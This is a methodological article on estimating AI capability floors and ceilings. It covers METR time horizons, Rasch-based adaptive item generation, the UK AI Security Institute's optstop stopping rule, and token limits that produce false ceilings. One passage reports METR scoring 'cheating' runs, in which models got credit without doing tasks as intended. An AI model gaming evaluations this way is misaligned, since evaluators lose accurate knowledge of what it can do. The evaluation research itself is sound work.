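Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. That implies a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 45%. The curve is symmetrical, so the 20% ceiling should be about five times as long as the 50% horizon. A model with a four-hour 50% horizon would have its floor at 48 minutes and its ceiling at 20 hours. If newer models follow the same curve, any model with a 50% horizon above six hours has a ceiling beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

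The floor isn't measured separately either. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, points out that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve independently. If a model improves only on the longest tasks, its curve can become flatter, which lowers its 80% horizon even though it does no worse on the short tasks.

### Whether human time measures difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on the logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

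Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also estimated each model's ability on a Rasch-type scale, without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched the horizons from the straight-line fit. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where the hours are misleading.

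The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time of the best models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of the rate of progress than of any one model's level.

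### Running out of failures

METR introduced a suite of 228 tasks in January 2026. It includes 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or longer, up from 14, and five of 16 hours or more. METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and relies on estimates for the others.

The extra tasks helped until stronger models arrived. For Claude Opus 4.5, they lowered the upper end of the 95% interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published the measurement for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

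| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | – |

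Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite is nearly saturated and strong models are hard to tell apart. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

The upper ends of the intervals grow because so few failures remain. METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws a new sample from the recorded tasks and runs, including some several times and others not at all, and refits the curve to each sample. Suppose a model failed only three of the 228 tasks. If METR drew tasks one at a time, about 5% of the samples would contain none of the three. The model would have a perfect record in those samples, and the upper end of its 95% interval would be infinite.

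### What a perfect record can show

Maximum likelihood picks the ability that makes the recorded answers most probable. If a system solves every item, a higher ability always makes that record more probable, so there is no best finite value. In the Rasch model, the estimate is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number:

number solved = sum of P over all items given

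At any finite ability, every P is below 1, so the sum never reaches the number of items. A system that fails every item causes the same problem, because every P is also above 0 and the sum never reaches zero.

The program starts by assuming that very high abilities are improbable. This assumption, called a prior, keeps the ability estimate finite. The next table assumes that a system solves every item, that all are Rasch items of difficulty 0, and that the prior is normal with a mean of zero. Each estimate is the most probable ability. The last column uses no prior and gives the ability at which a system would have a 5% chance of solving every item.

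| Items, all solved | Estimate, prior with standard deviation 1 | Estimate, prior with standard deviation 2 | 95% lower limit, no prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63 | 2.65 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 2.13 | 3.18 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 4.48 | 3.49 |

Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the estimate by about one unit without any new answers. With 100 items, the narrower prior puts the estimate below the lower limit, at a level that the answers alone make implausible. After a perfect record, a tester should therefore report the lower limit and describe any upper limit as an assumption. METR's "at least 16 hours" is a lower limit of this kind. Regularization, which penalizes extreme values when fitting a curve, has much the same effect as a prior but is less visible. In March 2026, METR corrected a regularization mistake that had affected its published horizons.

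Establishing a very reliable floor takes many tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A model with a 99% chance on each task would solve all 300 only about 5% of the time, so even a perfect record would barely establish that the model is that reliable. The scoring would also have to be almost free of errors, because if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length.

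### Cheating and longer tasks

Near the top of the suite, a decision about scoring can matter more than sampling error. METR's reviewers look for cheating, meaning runs in which a model gets credit without doing the task as intended. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave horizons of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored these runs. A cheated run is poor evidence of whether the model could have done the task honestly, so there is little basis for counting it as either a success or a failure. Running the task again would help only if the model then attempted it honestly.

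METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations in November. These evaluations include more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. If designs are graded only as useful or not useful, every model fails and the task can't distinguish between them.

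Adding longer tasks extends the scale, but the horizon still depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve through these two figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to serve models to users.

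The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites company data like these to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The OpenAI figures support his claim about the level of capability, although they come from different models and use estimated task lengths. They also show fast progress since March, when the agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the longer ones.

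### Generating items near a model's limit

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a ceiling effect. Two models scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but were more than 20 points apart on the harder SuperGPQA. The paper's method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, tries to supply harder items only when a model needs them.

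Dynamic Boundary Evaluation has a separate scale for each of four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, following instructions with several constraints, and keeping to a correct answer under pressure. "Ability" on each scale means how consistently the model behaves as intended.

Each item combines a plain request with up to three modifications that make it harder, such as a length limit or a persuasive objection. For each scale, Wang and colleagues generated 500 random combinations and gave each one to nine reference models 40 times, for a total of 180,000 answers per scale. They kept an item only if at least one reference model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. An item that every model always passes has no finite difficulty estimate, for the same reason that a perfect record gives no finite ability estimate. This left between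 183 and 416 items per scale, and they estimated the items' difficulties with the Rasch model. They call the remaining items anchor items because their difficulties stay fixed from then on.

A new model first takes an ordinary adaptive test on the anchor items. If its estimated ability lies outside the range of the reference models, a search program makes new items for it. The program picks a request and some modifications, runs the combination on the model several times, and scores the resulting pass rate:

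reward = 1 − 2 × |pass rate − 0.5|

A pass rate of 50% earns a reward of 1, 75% earns 0.5, and 0% or 100% earns nothing. The program then favours requests and modifications that have earned high rewards. It tends to add modifications when items are too easy and use fewer when they are too hard. This resembles a staircase, except that the program searches for useful items instead of choosing them from a stock. It aims to find about 50 items, and stops early if its budget runs out or several rounds produce nothing new.

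The nine reference models then answer each new item, again 40 times. Their abilities are already known, so their pass rates give the item's difficulty on the existing scale. The new model then gets an updated ability estimate based on both the anchor items and the new items.

### How well the extension works

When Wang and colleagues tried the search on the nine reference models, stronger models generally received harder items. The rank correlation between model strength and item difficulty was 0.90 to 0.97 on the four scales, and 0.82 to 0.97 when they left out each model's answers to the items found for it. The search was meant to find items with a predicted pass rate of 50%, but the average ranged from 35% to 83% depending on the model.

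The anchor scale was fairly stable. Leaving out one reference model at a time hardly changed the order of the items, and no model's estimated ability changed by more than 0.082 units. Item difficulties changed 2.5 to 3.6 times as much as they would by chance if the Rasch model fit exactly, so its fit is imperfect.

Wang and colleagues then tested five other models on all four scales. Seven of the 20 results fell outside the reference range, and they completed the search for six of these. The table compares the estimates from the short adaptive test with those from all the anchor items, before and after adding new items.

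| Scale and model | Reference range | Adaptive, before | All anchors, before | Adaptive, after | All anchors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Falcon-H1R | −0.76 to 1.05 | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| Harmful requests, phi-4 | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Harmful requests, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| Harmless requests, Falcon-H1R | −1.27 to 0.81 | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 | −2.22 |
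| Constraints, Falcon-H1R | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 1.76 |
| Pressure, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −2.44 to 2.18 | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |

The new items cut the average gap between the two estimates from 0.68 to 0.31 units. Some of this reduction is inevitable, because both estimates now share about 50 items. The remaining gaps are far larger than the standard errors of 0.022 to 0.048 suggest. These standard errors are calculated as if the item difficulties were known exactly, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

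The last row shows a different weakness, because the adaptive estimate for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 1.78, is inside the reference range while its estimate on the full set of anchors is well outside. A program that relied on the adaptive estimate alone would not have started the search. Testers could guard against this by giving every model a few of the hardest and easiest anchor items before deciding whether to search.

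The method also can't extend a scale very far in one step. The best reference model has an ability of 1.05 on the harmful-request scale. It should pass an item of difficulty 3.6 about 7% of the time, or three times in 40 attempts, which is just enough for a rough estimate of the item's difficulty. It would pass an item of difficulty 7 less than 0.3% of the time, so all nine reference models would probably fail every attempt, and the item would have no finite difficulty estimate. To place such an item, testers would first need to add stronger models to the reference group, and any error in placing those models on the scale would carry over to the new items.

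Wang and colleagues note that the search can only combine the requests and modifications they collected, and that three of the four scales depend on language models to write and judge the items. They also tested only fairly small models, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. It is unclear whether modifications like these would be hard enough for the most capable models.

### An adaptive version of METR's suite

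METR could start an adaptive test from the difficulties that Nguyen and Fithian estimated. The time humans take would be a poor guide to difficulty on its own for tasks of two to 30 minutes, because longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for models.

METR would save more on weak models than on strong ones, because long tasks cost the most to run. A model with a ten-minute horizon has only about a 3% chance of completing an eight-hour task, so METR could skip most of the 31 longest tasks when testing it. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, METR could skip the original suite's 66 tasks that take people 30 seconds or less, which together give less than half as much information as one task at the horizon. But those tasks are very cheap to run, and METR would still need the long ones.

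Running each task fewer times would probably save more. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on the same task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. In METR's example, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 has a 50% chance of solving each mixed task on any run, six runs of one task give about as much information as single runs of 1.4 different tasks. Running every task once instead of six times would cut the number of runs by five-sixths and raise the standard error by about 18%.

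Cutting the number of runs wouldn't shorten the work proportionally. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day in theory, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs. A multistage test would suit METR best. It would run a few tasks of every length once, then run a larger block of tasks near the estimated horizon in parallel.

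No adaptive rule can supply the missing long tasks, and METR can't easily generate them the way Wang and colleagues generate theirs. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a long task has to be one coherent piece of work. Timing people on four attempts at each of 20 new 100-hour tasks would also take 8,000 hours of skilled work, more than three times the 2,529 hours behind the original paper. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between difficulty and human time may change on longer tasks.

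METR could instead place new tasks on the scale by how often models solve them, as Dynamic Boundary Evaluation does, without using human times. That would be cheaper, but the resulting ability estimate would not be in hours, and the method would work only for tasks that some models solve and others fail.

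## Stopping repeated runs early: the UK AI Security Institute's optstop

An AI model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. METR therefore runs every task six times, but six runs are too many for a task the model always solves and too few for one it solves once in fifty attempts. A tester who repeats items needs a rule for when to stop repeating an item, in addition to a rule for when to stop giving new items.

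Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), they calculated that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of the benchmark (4,500 task runs) and a one-point improvement about 36 (18,000 task runs).

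Many of those runs would add no new information. In *ContractBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, 86.6% of model-task pairs gave the same result on all three runs. Eight of the 33 tasks produced most of the variation.

### How optstop works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, released a free program called optstop in August 2026 to cut down on such runs. *Knowing When to Stop*, by the institute's Toby Pilditch, describes it. The program tracks a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, given the results so far and some starting assumptions. It does this for each item and each group of items, such as all the items one model attempts on one benchmark.

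The main rule stops repeated runs of an item or group when its interval is narrower than a set width. Pilditch used a 97% probability interval and a width of 0.05, or about 2.5 percentage points either way. A second rule ends the runs when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. If neither rule applies, the program completes the planned runs.

A single item needs many runs to meet the 0.05 limit on interval width. If a model passes an item on all ten runs, optstop's formula still gives an interval from about 75% to 100%. The width falls below 0.05 only after 58 straight passes. With ten planned runs, no item could meet the limit on its own, so any saving has to come from stopping whole groups.

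For a group, the program assumes that the items' success rates vary around a common average, and it pulls the estimate for an item with few runs towards that average. It then calculates an interval for the mean success rate over the items:

group success rate = (rate on item 1 + rate on item 2 + ... + rate on item N) / N

This interval accounts for random variation between runs, but not for the choice of items in the benchmark. Suppose a model always solves 100 of 200 items and always fails the others. Its score is 50% on every run, so the interval becomes very narrow. But if the 200 items are a sample from a larger pool, the model's success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be from 43% to 57%.

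The same limitation probably explains a weak result in Pilditch's simulations, where 94% intervals contained the true average only about 80% of the time. The true average was that of the population from which the simulated items came. Under the simulation's settings, differences between items and luck between runs contributed equally to the error, so a 94% interval that allows only for luck between runs would contain the true average about 82% of the time.

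Checking the interval repeatedly can also cause errors. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that an ordinary confidence interval may lose its guarantee of how often it contains the true value when the tester uses the results to decide when to stop. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that keeps this guarantee whenever the tester stops. *CELEUS* (2026) uses similar methods. Pilditch relies on the Bayesian principle, familiar from discontinue rules, that the stop itself adds no information. This principle holds if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are correct, but it doesn't guarantee how often the intervals will contain the true value.

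### The nine tests

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item. He completed all the runs, noted where optstop would have stopped, and compared the score at that point with the final one.

| Scoring | Benchmark and model | Runs before stopping | Runs saved | Items seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | MATH Level 5, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 318 | 84% | 200 |
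| Pass or fail | GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o | 815 | 59% | 198 |
| Pass or fail | MMLU, GPT-4o | about 460 | 77% | 200 |
| Whole marks, 0–10 | WritingBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50-token limit | about 490 | 75% | 200 |
| Whole marks, 0–10 | The same, 500-token limit | 857 | 57% | 200 |
| Whole marks, 0–10 | The same, 5,000-token limit | 152 | 92% | 152 |
| Continuous | The same, 50-token limit | 54 | 97% | 54 |
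| Continuous | The same, 500-token limit | 142 | 93% | 142 |
| Continuous | The same, 5,000-token limit | 100 | 95% | 100 |

MATH Level 5 contains hard math problems, and WritingBench contains writing tasks. The token limits cut off the model's replies to produce low, medium and high scores.

The early scores differed from the final ones by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is accurate enough for most purposes when estimating a model's average score.

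The savings are large partly because the plans included many repeated runs. Running every item just once would have saved 90% of the runs, more than optstop saved in five of the nine settings, but the score would have been less precise. On GPQA Diamond, the interval would have been about 0.10 wide instead of 0.05. In the other four settings, optstop stopped before it had run every item once, so it skipped all the repeats and some items entirely. A tester who needs a result on every item, for example because some items test for a particular danger, should not let the program stop a group that early.

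Pilditch also tested, item by item, whether the early and final scores were practically the same. Six settings passed and three were undecided. Two of the undecided settings used pass-or-fail scores, and both passed the test when he widened the allowed difference from 0.02 to 0.05. Pooling all nine settings gave an average difference of 0.0003, which Pilditch regards as resolving the undecided ones. But errors in individual settings can nearly cancel out in that average and still matter to a tester who runs only one setting.

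The third undecided setting used whole marks, for which optstop tracks the most common mark instead of the average. When Pilditch replayed the three whole-mark settings in 15 random orders each, the interval contained the final average in 0, 12 and 1 of the 15 replays, respectively. A tester who reports average marks needs to calculate a separate interval for the average.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* argues for optstop mainly by pointing to long evaluations, some of which need hundreds of millions of tokens. None of the nine settings included such tasks, and six shared one model and one benchmark. Long evaluations usually have fewer runs to cut. In a smaller trial with 100 items and five runs per item, optstop saved 52% on TruthfulQA and 46% on RACE-H, a reading test. Still, when each run costs hundreds of dollars, skipping even a few is worthwhile.

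Unlike a staircase, optstop can start a run before earlier ones finish. In one test, the stopping rule was met at run 247, but the program didn't stop until run 259 because other runs were already under way.

### Rare successes

A string of failures can make a success rate look precisely known when the model would occasionally succeed. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with no successes:

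95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When a trial finds no side effects, medical researchers use 3/n as an approximate upper bound on the side-effect rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects. The equivalent question for an AI model is how good the elicitation was, because the bound applies only to the prompts and tools the tester used.

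*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) turns the formula into a stopping rule. The tester chooses a success rate low enough to ignore and stops after enough consecutive failures to rule out anything higher. For a rate of 1%, that takes 299 failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches the same number for harmful outputs, and points out that no number of failures can settle whether the model is able to produce the output at all, but one reproduced success can.

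optstop has a safeguard for such cases. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the program multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit. The real width must then be below 0.01 instead of 0.05. For a single item that the model always fails, this raises the number of runs needed from 58 to about 295, close to the 299 in the simpler rule.

None of the nine settings triggered the safeguard, because even GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 5% of the MATH problems. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. The program stopped after 910 runs and estimated the rate at 0.8%, compared with 120 runs and an estimate of 2.7% without the safeguard. At a rate of 0.65%, a tester has a 46% chance of seeing no success in 120 runs and about a 0.3% chance of seeing none in 910.

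But in that test, Pilditch had set the safeguard to switch on below 10% instead of the default 1%. The estimate after 120 runs was 2.7%. If the program compares that estimate with the threshold, the default safeguard would not have switched on and the test would have stopped too soon. A tester looking for rare successes should raise the threshold or set a minimum number of runs.

The tester should report the number of successes and runs along with the program's estimate. The group calculation never puts an item's success rate below 0.25%, so it can't show that a rate is lower.

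The number of items the failures cover also matters. Three hundred failures could come from one run on each of 300 items or ten runs on each of 30. In the second case, the model's average success rate on those 30 items is probably below 1%. But if results hardly vary between runs, the model could still solve up to 9.5% of similar items, the same bound as after one failed run on each of the 30.

### Random order and graded order

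The group rule assumes that the results so far are typical of those to come, so optstop needs the items in random order. A graded sequence doesn't meet this requirement because it gives the easy items first. Inspect, the AISI software that runs the tests, can shuffle the items but doesn't by default.

Suppose a benchmark has five levels of 40 items, and a model's success rates on them are 95%, 80%, 50%, 20% and 5%, an average of 50%. A staged test runs each of the 40 easiest items ten times before moving to the next level. After those 400 runs, the interval is about 0.047 wide. If all five levels are in one group, optstop stops there and reports a success rate of about 95%, a precise estimate based only on the easiest level.

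Even an order that isn't deliberately graded can cause errors. The largest error in the nine settings, 0.022, came from the continuous setting with the 5,000-token limit, where optstop used only the first 100 items in a fixed order. Results from random orders of the continuous data typically varied by less than 0.008 at the stopping points, so the fixed order was probably related to how well the model scored.

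Pilditch also replayed all the settings in 15 random orders each. For pass-or-fail and continuous scores, all 90 intervals contained the final score. This is good evidence that one random order works about as well as another, but he didn't try a graded order.

### Running optstop within each level

The tester can solve this by making each difficulty level a separate group and shuffling the items within it. The levels can then be taken in any order, because a result at one level doesn't affect the interval at another. Pilditch recommends separate groups for any factor that may affect performance, including difficulty. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) supports this, as it found that the stability of results varies with the task's difficulty and the model's capability.

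Separate groups cost more, because each level needs its own precise estimate. For the model above, the approximate number of runs would be:

| Level | Success rate | Runs for a width of 0.05 | Runs for a width of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 358 | 23 |
| 2 | 80% | 1,206 | 76 |
| 3 | 50% | 1,884 | 118 |
| 4 | 20% | 1,206 | 76 |
| 5 | 5% | 358 | 23 |

These figures hold if the items within a level are about equally hard for the model. If some are much easier than others, fewer runs are enough. With ten runs of each item, a level has only 400 runs, so at a width of 0.05 the three middle levels would use all 400. The whole test would take 1,916 of its 2,000 runs at that width, and 316 at a width of 0.2.

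The looser width is usually better for finding a floor and a ceiling, because a tester needs to know whether the success rate at a level is above 80% or below 20%, not whether it is 94% or 96%. The tester can save more runs by stopping a level as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of the cut-off. If a model fails 14 different items at a level, one run each, the upper bound on its success rate is 19%. Likewise, 14 straight successes put the lower bound above 80%. But a tester who needs to rule out a 1% chance of success, as some dangerous-capability evaluations might require, needs about 300 straight failures.

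## When failing an item does not mark a ceiling

Three hundred straight failures can show that a model almost never solves a given set of items. An adaptive test usually also assumes that the model would fail harder items, so it stops giving them. A tester who treats the result as a general limit also assumes that the model could not have solved the failed items with more time or better tools. Both assumptions have sometimes been wrong for AI models.

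### A model that fails in the middle

In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models items at six graded levels, L0 to L5. Each item describes a simulated house in words. L0 asks for a fact about one object, L1 for its relation to something nearby, and L2 for a combination of several relations. At L3 the model must work out directions from a different viewpoint, at L4 it must track changes after an action, and at L5 it must write out the arrangement of objects and containers as structured data.

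Some of the English results, in percent, were:

| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87 | 88 | 49 | 15 | 56 | 96 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81 | 99 | 43 | 29 | 71 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89 | 83 | 52 | 26 | 57 | 71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70 | 80 | 62 | 14 | 49 | 70 |
| Falcon3-10B | 64 | 75 | 42 | 16 | 45 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 48 | 44 | 1 | 54 | 44 |

Scores for L0 to L4 are pass rates, while L5 scores give partial credit. Pan and colleagues report a sharp drop at L3 for 12 of the 13 models, leaving out the smallest, which scored close to chance even at L0. Two of the 12, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, never took L0 to L2, so the drop was measured for only ten models, all of which did better at L4 than at L3.

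Suppose a tester gives Qwen2.5-32B 12 items per level and uses the vocabulary test's discontinue rule, which stops testing at a level with eight or more errors. If all the items in a level are equally hard for the model, testing stops at L2 about 22% of the time and at L3 in almost all other cases. Fewer than 2% of tests reach L4. A rule that stops at the first level with a success rate of 20% or less would end the test at L3 for eight of the ten models.

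All eight passed more than a third of the L4 items, so L3 can't be their ceiling, since a ceiling requires failure at every harder level too. Their ceiling is at L5 or beyond, so the rule puts it at least two levels too low. If partial credit at L5 counts as success, none of the eight has a ceiling within the sequence, and the rule is off by at least three levels.

A simple staircase makes the same mistake. In about 78% of tests of Qwen2.5-32B, a staircase that starts at L0 and stops after six reversals never reaches L4. The reversals in those tests average a little under L2. If the tester assumes that the levels are one Rasch unit apart, the 20% ceiling is 1.39 levels above that average, near L3.

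The staircase designed to find a ceiling, which gets easier only after three failures in a row, has a better chance of crossing the gap. The model has a 38% chance of solving at least one of three L3 items, and a single success moves the test up to L4. With six reversals, about a quarter of these tests still stop below L4, while most of the others reach the top. Two tests of the same model could therefore give very different ceilings, and neither would look faulty. The model's results don't meet Levitt's one requirement for a staircase, that success becomes less likely as the items get harder.

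### The wrong order, or a different order for each model

Pan and colleagues ordered the levels by the kind of reasoning involved. To see whether L3 was hard only for models, they gave L3 and L4 items to at least three native speakers of each of the study's eight languages, who weren't allowed to take notes. The speakers solved none of the L3 items and about 41% of the L4 items. The samples were small and deliberately included many hard items, but the results suggest that L3 is in the wrong place in the order. All ten models also scored lowest on L3 in English, so a tester who had calibrated the levels first would have put L3 last and been correct to stop there.

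Calibration can't fix everything, because which tasks are hardest also varies between models. GPT-4o passed only 2% of the English L3 tasks about what changes after a rotation, but 45% of the tasks that involve converting a direction from the viewer's position into a general one. Gemma-3-27B showed the opposite pattern, passing 37% of the rotation tasks and 3% of the conversion tasks. Whichever kind comes first in a graded sequence, the order will be wrong for one of these models.

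Scores also depend on the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 10% of the L3 items when asked to answer directly and 43% when asked to reason step by step. The 26% in the table is the average of the two. Only the direct prompt puts the model below the 20% cut-off. But the step-by-step prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's L3 score by 16 points. It also often led to answers in the wrong format at L5, where Mistral-7B's share of correctly formatted answers fell from 70% to 7%. A tester who changed prompts to get past L3 could therefore cause a failure at L5 that had little to do with spatial reasoning.

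### Whether people and models find the same items hard

Designers often grade items by how hard people find them, or by a rough substitute such as school grade or the number of steps in the solution. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared such measures with difficulties estimated by the Rasch model from the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset. The strongest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics benchmark, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in another. In the first benchmark, the number of steps correlated with difficulty at −0.08. In MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, items with longer answers tended to be easier for models (−0.28).

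Answer length is a poor measure of what people find hard, so some of these low correlations may be weak evidence about people. Studies with better measures find moderate agreement. In *RIDE* (2025), 35 models tended to do worse on competition mathematics questions that people rated harder (a rank correlation of −0.52 between difficulty rating and model accuracy over 2,000 questions). In *HUME* (2025), human and model scores correlated at 0.52 across 19 combinations of task and language. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used real test-takers' answers. Its highest correlations, on a set of reading items, ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model, while some history items for fourth-graders gave negative correlations.

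If difficulties are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 between human and model difficulty means that when one of two randomly chosen items is harder for people, it is also harder for models about two times in three. The agreement is weaker for items that people find almost equally hard. A test can therefore use the human order to separate items into a few widely spaced levels, but not to build a fine sequence in which three failures in a row end the test.

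For some skills, ranking items by how hard they are for people may be no use at all in testing models. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) built a 184-item vocabulary test with increasingly rare English words. Rare words are harder for people, but all the items were about equally easy for the models.

Ordering items by other models' answers works better. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten groups by estimated difficulty, then tested models from the Qwen3 family, which they hadn't used for the estimates. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group to the hardest. This is good evidence that the order holds on average, though not for every item. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the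 collection, even as their overall scores rise.

### Failing because the tokens ran out

A model can also fail a task because the test stops it before it reaches an answer. Most tests of AI agents limit the tokens a model may use on each task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of this limit on seven benchmarks, with up to 12 models and five runs per task.

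| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | work on a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software engineering | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many subjects | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench (Hard) | medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
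| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | short hacking tasks | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | a simulated cyberattack in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

These limits are one to three orders of magnitude above the usual ones. The usual limit is about 64,000 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam and about 16,000 for HealthBench. When a run exceeded the model's context window, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The models could also submit more than one answer, but they received feedback on whether each answer was correct in only some runs.

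AISI reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gain on mathematics and academic questions was about 22%, although the limit for Humanity's Last Exam was only 5 million. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

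McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit repeated answers improved results on every benchmark and accounted for part of the overall improvement. They also found that knowing whether an answer was correct mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Allowing retries with this feedback is a fair way to test a model's hacking ability, because a hacker can see whether an attack has worked, but it is less fair for a model that has to give a doctor one answer.

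Larger token budgets helped most on the items that take people longest. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks had no successful run below 10 million tokens. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens any model needed rose with the time a person would take, following a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. The token limit also affects the capability floor. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million moved the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to 14.

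A token limit can therefore produce a false ceiling that looks very much like a real one. It cuts off the longest tasks first, so success falls steadily as difficulty rises and stays low at every higher level. Testing the next level would have exposed the mistake in the spatial test, but here it would only produce more failures.

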